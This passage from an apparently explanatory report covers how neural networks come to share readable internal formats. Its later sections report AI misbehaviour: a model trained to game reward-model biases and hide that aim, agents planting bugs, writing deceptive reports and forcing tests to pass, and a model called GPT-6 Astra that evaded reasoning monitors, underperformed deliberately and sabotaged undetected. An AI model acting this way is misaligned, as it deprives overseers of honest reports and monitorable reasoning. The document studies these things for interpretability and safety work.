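Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, often has the opposite effect to a connection cost because it favours reading a signal through more connections. Suppose that four neurons carry identical copies of a signal and a downstream unit needs a total weight of 1 from them. One connection of weight 1 has a squared penalty of 1, whereas four connections of weight 0.25 have a total penalty of 0.25. A penalty on the weights' absolute sizes is the same in both cases, and only a connection cost, which penalises each connection,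 favours the single one. The networks that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull had neither a changing target nor a connection cost to separate their parts.

### Many tasks with simple readers

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained feedforward networks on many tasks at the same time instead of one after another, using both labelled examples and rewards. The networks developed abstract representations, which encode a variable in much the same way when other variables change. These representations let the networks learn new tasks from few examples and generalise reliably.

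Algebra shows why this could happen. Suppose that a network responds to approaching animals with two outputs, each a linear function of its internal state. One output has to give an animal's size plus its distance, and the other has to give its size minus its distance. If they give 8 and 2, the size is 5 and the distance is 3. Adding the two outputs and halving the total gives the size. This calculation is also a linear function of the internal state, so a third output could read the size directly from that state, although neither task required the size on its own.

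For any number of tasks, let z be the list of variables, h the internal state, W the readers' weights and C the weights that define how each task depends on the variables. Correct answers require

W h = C z

If the tasks depend on the variables in enough different ways, the pseudoinverse C⁺ recovers them:

z = C⁺ W h

A fixed linear reader can then recover every variable. With only one task, such as size minus distance, W h is a single number, and the state could represent the remaining information in any way or discard it. Making every variable linearly readable may also explain why new tasks need few examples. If a new task depends on size and distance, a reader has to learn little more than how to weight them.

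The algebra assumes that each task needs an exact number. Yes-or-no tasks constrain the code less, because a reader that fires for animals above a certain size only needs larger and smaller animals to fall on different sides of a threshold. Adding readers with other thresholds forces the code to keep sizes in order, but the spacing can still be uneven.

Tasks that depend on certain combinations of variables push the network away from this simple form. Suppose the network should respond if an animal is large or near, but not both. A simple reader's outputs for the two cases that require a response must add up to the same total as its outputs for the two that don't, so no choice of weights and threshold works. The state needs an extra direction for the combination. A network with many such tasks would need many extra directions, and its code would become harder to reuse.

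Brains may face a similar pressure. A conference abstract in the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) describes recordings from monkeys performing a task whose rules repeatedly reversed. Activity in the hippocampus and two frontal regions encoded several variables at once in a form that allowed generalisation, and a network trained by gradient descent developed similar representations. The resemblance doesn't establish that learning many tasks produced these representations in either case.

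The simplicity of the readers matters as much as the number of tasks. In Michel and colleagues' signalling games, listeners could learn every speaker's code, which removed the pressure for a common one. A reader that can only compute a weighted sum can't do much translating, so the writer has to supply the variable in a form the reader can easily use. Even then, two components that both write "size" need not use the same direction for it unless a further condition holds, such as readers receiving both writers' messages through the same weights.

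Language models learn many tasks by default, and the J-space state for "France" serves several of them, as this account would predict. But some of the components that read this state are whole layers, which can translate between representations better than a single linear reader could. The pressure to standardise representations should therefore be strongest where little processing remains between the state and its use.

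### A workspace with a few slots

Designers can also build a restricted channel into the network. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one based on global workspace theory, the theory of consciousness that later gave the J-space study its title. Specialist modules communicate through a small set of shared slots rather than directly. At each step they compete to write to the slots, and every module can then read all of them.

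Let R be a matrix with one row for each specialist's state, and M a matrix with one row for each slot. The basic writing step is

M ← softmax( M W_q (R W_e)ᵀ / √d ) R W_v

The product inside the brackets scores how well each specialist's state matches each slot, and d, the length of the vectors being compared, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns these scores into the proportions in which each slot mixes the specialists' messages. In a stricter version, only the few highest-scoring specialists can write to the slots. The specialists then read the slots in a similar way and add the result to their own states.

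A shared workspace reduces computation because the work grows with the number of specialists instead of the number of pairs, as it does with a common store for many detectors. Goyal and colleagues also argue that the specialists need a common language. In a car, a loud noise and the sight of a child in the road should both be able to override routine steering, so danger signals have to look alike whichever specialist sends them. Each specialist can still use whatever internal representations suit it, which is close to Ruthenis's picture of heuristics.

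Every specialist's state passes through the same matrices, W_e and W_v, so the equations impose a common frame rather than just encouraging one, much as shared values do in grouped-query attention. If one specialist scrambled its state, the shared matrices would turn it into a meaningless message. Training determines what each direction in the frame represents.

The clearest test of the limit on slots used a model that predicts the paths of bouncing balls. The researchers scored how well the model kept different balls in different parts of its state, with 1 being perfect.

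| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

The workspace made predictions worse with two slots and barely improved them with ten, so a designer would have to find the right size for each problem. The sharp drop in benefit between eight and ten slots is hard to explain by capacity alone, since a model with ten slots could leave two unused.

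Results on other tasks were positive but uneven. On an object-tracking test, a transformer with a workspace scored 71.3% and an ordinary one 70.8%, a gap within the variation between runs. When the researchers trained agents on one Atari game and then moved them to another, the workspace raised median performance by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

None of these tests measures the format directly. A stronger test would add a specialist trained in another network, or disable the specialist that usually writes a message and have a different one supply it. The models were also small and mostly handled images, so the tests can't show whether a few slots would help a large language model, whose residual stream can hold far more at once.

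### Transformers with most weights held at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformer language models on Python code with the usual loss, but severely limited the connections within them. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, or longer for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

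They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance when everything outside it was frozen at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

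The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer writes two signals to the residual stream. One is active after any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to where the closing mark belongs.

In this circuit, individual numbers in the stream have meanings. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, since a rotated stream works equally well, but here most rotations would need more connections than the limit on weights allows. If the stream were rotated by an eighth of a turn, a component that reads one number with a weight of 1 would have to read two numbers with weights of about 0.71, doubling its connections. Limiting connections therefore favours a code in which each concept occupies few numbers, which people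 can examine one at a time.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, even in the complete model. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is some evidence that the sparse model's method isn't limited to sparse models, although different methods could share the weakness.

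Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser worsened its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both the predictions and the circuits, but the zeros still use computation because current chips are built for dense matrices. The team doesn't expect the method to produce a frontier model, and had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

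To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. These results are preliminary, and a translator can show that two codes correspond without showing that they are the same.

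### Tests and variations in 2026

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. The search method could also find circuits that weren't there. Drori searched for a circuit that follows male names with "is" and female names with "when", which the model had no reason to contain. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

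Another task used sentences with two people, in which the pronoun had to match the first. Drori gave the search only examples in which the two had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when the genders matched, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Those circuits probably chose the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori fixed removed parts at zero instead of at their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. The results cast doubt on the search method and leave open whether sparse training itself produces simpler networks.

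In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe a test that doesn't depend on finding a circuit. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. They also required the rule to keep working on new text, to rule out luck.

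By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that holds up. A weight could also follow a regular pattern that a single rule about the surrounding words can't express.

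Restricting activity takes less compute than restricting connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer be active at a time. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for one of the same width. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That estimate comes from 35 small models and may not hold for large ones.

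To see what happens without the restriction, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer to copy the sparse one. Each neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original neurons. The copy's inputs and outputs were nearly the same as the original's, but a person could no longer assign one meaning to each neuron.

Ordinary training may still leave some units tidier than this implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a language model's own neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Weights are a less reliable guide to a network's circuits. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, found harmful connections of every size in a trained transformer, apparently side effects of storing several functions in the same weights. Reading only the largest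 connections could therefore miss important circuits and highlight accidental ones.

Scaling weight-sparse models remains an unsolved problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still reports that readability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and lists the extra computation as an obstacle.

### Separate parts with incompatible codes

The retina task shows why dividing a network into modules needn't give them a shared format. Suppose the left detector outputs 1 for an object and 0 for none, while the right detector does the opposite. The final unit can subtract the right output from the left. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires only when there are objects on both sides, and with a threshold of −0.5, it fires when there is an object on at least one side. Q is the same as it would be if the detectors shared a code, because it counts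 only connections. Changing the goal still requires changing only the threshold, so neither a connection cost nor alternating goals would push the two detectors towards the same code.

The opposite codes would cause problems only if a reader received both signals through the same connection, as with the two writers on one wire. The table compares the pressures by their effects and drawbacks.

| Pressure | What it tends to produce | Cost | Present in ordinary large-scale training? |
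| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals that alternate but share subgoals | Separate parts | Performance drops after each switch | Rarely, because batches mix tasks |
| A charge for each connection | Separate parts | None visible in small evolved networks | No, and weight decay can favour more connections |
| Many tasks with simple readers | Variables in a reusable format | Enough varied tasks, and extra room for awkward combinations | Yes, though later layers can do some translating |
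| A shared workspace with few slots | A shared format on the channel, and some division of labour | Worse results if there are too few or too many slots | Partly, since the residual stream is shared but much larger |
| Most weights held at zero | Small separate circuits with some human-readable units | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | No |
| Few neurons active at a time | Human-readable units | Wider layers | Only loosely, in models that use a few expert blocks per token |

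## Whether a shared format is readable to people

Even if every component in a network used the same code, an engineer might not be able to read it. Weight-sparse training makes some units readable by restricting the whole network. Readable codes might also emerge without such restrictions, because learning about the same world may lead any capable system to concepts that people also use, and training on human text may tie a model's internal states to words.

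### Concepts that the world favours

The first reason comes mainly from John Wentworth, who posted the argument about scarce channels as johnswentworth. He calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. A sealed box of gas might contain 10²³ molecules, but collisions soon scramble the details of their motion, so nearly everything the gas does to its surroundings depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any person, neural network or alien that needs to predict whether the box will burst therefore has good reason to represent its pressure. Wentworth expects something similar for everyday objects. Most of the detail in a tree doesn't affect anything far away, and the part that does is roughly what people mean by "tree".

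The hypothesis is about which concepts networks represent, not how they encode them. Two networks could both represent pressure but along different directions, and an engineer would have to find each direction separately. Knowing the concept still helps a lot, because the engineer can take readings from a pressure gauge and fit a linear decoder to them.

A system can also use familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Llama 3's arithmetic produced ordinary numbers, but it used rules such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180", which people aren't normally taught. A natural concept may also be new to people. A network trained on radio signals might find a useful summary of them that has no name yet. People could presumably learn it, as they once learned about pressure, but they couldn't read it at first sight.

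### Do different models converge?

If some concepts suit the world better than others, separately trained models should come to represent things alike. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Huh and colleagues expected larger and better models to approach a shared representation of the world's statistical structure, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. For evidence, they checked whether two models place the same items close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity between models rose with performance, but that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging to.

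Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another, and 1 is a perfect match. Suppose that two models assign n items completely random and unrelated vectors of p numbers. Their expected score on the simplest version of CKA is about

p / (p + n)

With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for vectors of 100 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,000. Wider models can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

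Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they compared each score with the scores obtained after shuffling, which breaks the link between an item's representations in the two models. After this correction, the rise in scores with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. The rise remained for measures of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, although the distances to those neighbours didn't converge in the same way.

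Two models can give words the same nearest neighbours but space them differently. For example, one model might place "cat", "dog" and "tractor" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another might place them at 0, 4 and 9. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the gap between "dog" and "tractor" is nine times the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the first model and only 1.25 times in the second. A person could recognise the same groups in both models and still misjudge how strongly either one separates them.

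*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree about convergence because they use different criteria for it, and arranges those criteria in a single mathematical ordering. It also finds that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet, so the world alone doesn't determine what two models have in common.

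*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found an average CKA similarity score of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Random weights can't reflect anything about the world, so a high CKA score isn't evidence of shared concepts. The study proposes that trained models represent their inputs in a shared way but diverge in how they reason. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species while the brain systems that plan and act differ greatly. If that's right, convergence would help people least with reading a model's reasoning, which is the part they most want to read.

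None of these measures tests whether one system can read another's code. They generally ignore rotations, so two models could score perfectly while representing every concept in different directions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, model stitching, which checks whether two models' representations are interchangeable. Stitching usually requires training a small connection between the models, so it leaves the same doubt as the adapters that let language models exchange hidden states.

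*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a state represents. Suppose nearly all the wolves in two models' training photographs stand in snow. Both models might develop a state that responds to wolves and to snow, and an engineer seeing it respond to wolf pictures might label it "wolf". The state would also respond to a husky in the snow, so the label would be wrong even if the two models agreed perfectly. An engineer can find such mistakes by varying the animal and the background separately, but not by comparing one model with the other.

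### Internal states tied to words

Language models are connected more directly to human concepts because they learn from human writing. The need to produce words may help explain why the J-space is close to a model's vocabulary, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the model's inputs may matter too. A language model that reads and writes the same tokens can use them to represent both its input and its output, whereas an animal has to translate between very different things, its sensations and its muscle movements.

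The word lists can reveal things that a model's answers don't. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored it, and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 J-lens words, even after questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

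The lists can also correct a plausible misreading. One sparse autoencoder feature in Gurnee and colleagues' study was most active on technical passages, including ones about neutron capture and the expansion of the universe, so a person might reasonably label it "scientific writing". The J-lens instead linked it to words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model remarked that a test scenario was artificial in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28, which supports the J-lens reading.

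But a list of words still needs interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues had a language model check 18 claims about what another model was representing. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well with J-lens lists as with a tool that describes internal states in sentences. On a transcript about gaming a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lists and 10 with the sentences. The comparison favoured the sentence tool because the researchers took the correct answers from earlier work with it. Even so, a reader learns much less from "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" than from a statement of what the model has detected. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the lists at all, and they don't know whether those lists are noise or contain something people fail to recognise.

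### Training on reflections that the model never writes

If a model reasons with internal states tied to words it could say, changing what it would say should change how it behaves even when it doesn't say those words. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Haiku begin each one, and cut off its work at a random turn. In some cases, Haiku had already done something undesirable, such as making a function always return "False" to silence a failing test. In others, it was in a position to do so, and some cases were random. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

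Haiku also wrote the answers used for training. For each answer, the researchers gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for a reflection of two to four paragraphs that applied the relevant principles to the task. They then removed the principles and fine-tuned Haiku to produce the reflection from the unfinished task and the question alone. Only the reflection counted towards the loss, so Haiku never trained on a better way to continue the task.

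Training on a reflection could still affect how the model does the task. The model predicts the reflection's words using its internal states from earlier in the text, so gradient descent can make those words easier to predict by training the model to prepare the relevant concepts while it reads the task. Similarly, Deng and colleagues' models still benefited from written steps that they no longer produced.

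The researchers tested honesty without asking the model to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one in the code, and the model had to write a progress report. In 100 role-plays, the model had a job with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase a client's fees, and a user then asked an innocent question. The model responded to each case five times, and a language model scored the responses from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

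To test whether the new internal concepts caused the improvement, the researchers looked for ethics-related words, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active in the J-space. They then removed the vectors for these words from both versions of the model, 176 for the bug reports and 63 for the role-plays.

| Average deception score | Original model | After reflection training |
| --- | --- | --- |
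| Bug reports | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Bug reports, ethics vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Role-plays, ethics vectors removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the bug reports, removing the vectors shrank the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03 and left the original model's score unchanged. This is strong evidence that most of the improvement depended on those states. The role-play results are less clear, because removing the vectors made both models more deceptive and the difference between them fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained. The remaining improvement may have come from concepts missing from the researchers' word list or from changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

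The original model is a limited control because fine-tuning on thousands of passages about honesty might make a model more honest in general, whether or not the passages are reflections on its own unfinished work. Fine-tuning a second model on similar passages about unrelated situations would separate these explanations. Training on reflections about something other than ethics would show whether the method works more widely, which Gurnee and colleagues say they don't yet know.

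The result is unusual because ordinary text was enough to put chosen, readable concepts into a model's internal states and change its behaviour. It gives no evidence that the model would have developed those states if the researchers had rewarded only success at the task.

### Reasoning that only has to be right

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder to read, even though that reasoning starts out as an imitation of human writing and so seems like the most readable format a model could have. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early example. The company's researchers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes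 mixed English with Chinese.

The training method generates 16 attempts at each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Two attempts with the right answer earn the same reward, even if one is in plain English and the other switches language in every sentence. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They also added a reward for keeping to one language:

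language reward = words in the target language / all words

The reward is the share of words in the target language, so reasoning with 80 English words and 20 Chinese ones would earn 0.8 if the target were English. The reward made the reasoning more readable, but the researchers report that it slightly reduced performance. It is a narrow measure of readability, since 100 English words in a meaningless order would earn the full reward.

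Bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing isn't necessarily a step towards a private code. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes it to the languages the model had learned from. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning continued, models asked to reason in less common languages went back to the language that dominated their original training. Their performance in the less common languages fell sharply. Their reasoning was still in an ordinary human language, though perhaps not one the user could read.

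Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why a reward for correct answers allows more drastic changes. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the chance of earning the reward is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) π(z | x)

The sum covers all the reasoning the model might write. A model could write "apples" whenever a problem mentions oranges, and the reward wouldn't change as long as it reached the right answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on this reward puts no limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language. Training a model to imitate written examples does set a limit, because each departure from the examples raises the loss.

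They also prove that any cap on this drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they suggest that readable reasoning may have to reduce performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is about 0.14. At 99.99% the drift is about 0.60, and it goes to infinity as the model approaches certainty, even though the reasoning is still what people would write.

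Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model gave human-like reasoning and then correct answers on problems people can't solve, the words would have changed their meaning. But a model could also write a new and correct proof in plain English, which a person would be unlikely to write but could read perfectly well. The theorem also doesn't estimate how much would be lost in practice, and their experiments don't test it.

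### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

Those experiments compare reinforcement learning with imitation on school maths problems, using three small models and five runs of each kind of training. To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller gave other small models the first tenth of a piece of reasoning, then the first two tenths, and so on, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. They repeated the test with the other runs of the same model doing the guessing. In the table, a negative difference means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

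| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Difference for outside readers | Difference for other runs of the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen's reasoning stayed readable because it had little new to learn. Before training, Qwen could already answer about 61% of the problems, but it often continued past the answer and invented more questions. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%. The explanation is plausible, but with only three models to compare, some other difference between Qwen and the other two could be responsible.

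Separate Llama runs were less able to follow one another's output after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even though they started from the same weights and trained on the same problems. This looks like the signalling games, where each pair settled on its own code. But the readers never saw the question, so a model that left out the facts of the problem would score badly even if it wrote plain English.

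Results from larger models raise similar concerns, also with exceptions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models and tested how much partial reasoning helped two weaker models reach the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help slightly less (correlation −0.39), and the models' typical length of reasoning didn't explain this. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked second to last for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. Reasoning can also be unhelpful because it skips steps that a strong model doesn't need, which is a different problem from using strange words.

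Models do sometimes use strange words. Sullivan and Koller reproduce some of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear among comments about code. Their example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", is milder. It means that only owners can merge, which a reader can work out, but only after learning the idiom.

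### Readable words that leave something out

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability, or how well its written reasoning lets others detect misbehaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

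*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which defines the decrease by how much incriminating information Astra's reasoning contains. The decrease therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning had turned into gibberish. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include such information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also notes that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

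A format can stay readable while carrying less of what a reader needs to know. This limit also affects OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded. A revision of the card stresses that the figure covers only the reasoning the model writes down.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can do more computation between words. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning, though they said it didn't necessarily make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

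### Rewarding performance and rewarding readability

A reward for performance neither encourages nor discourages reasoning that people can read, so a model that starts with readable reasoning may keep it. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and Qwen's results are consistent with that. This tendency protects readability least when a task requires something new.

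Designers can add a separate reward for readability, with a weight λ:

total reward = R_answer + λ R_readable

Suppose a new shorthand raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 82% but lowers the readability score from 1 to 0.8. If λ is the weight on readability, the reward rises by 0.02 for accuracy and falls by 0.2λ for readability, so training favours the shorthand whenever λ is below 0.1. DeepSeek added its language reward at full weight, which would easily outweigh a gain of this size, and accepted slightly worse performance.

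Deciding what to reward is harder. A count of English words ignores meaning. A score from another language model is better, but models can read things that people can't. Sullivan and Koller describe work in which Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but language models could use almost as well as the original. A reader trained alongside the writer could also learn its private code, as listeners did in the signalling games, so the readers would have to be replaced regularly and some of them would have to be people. Putting pressure on the internal states themselves is also risky, because training a model against a detector of those states can change the representations that the detector reads.
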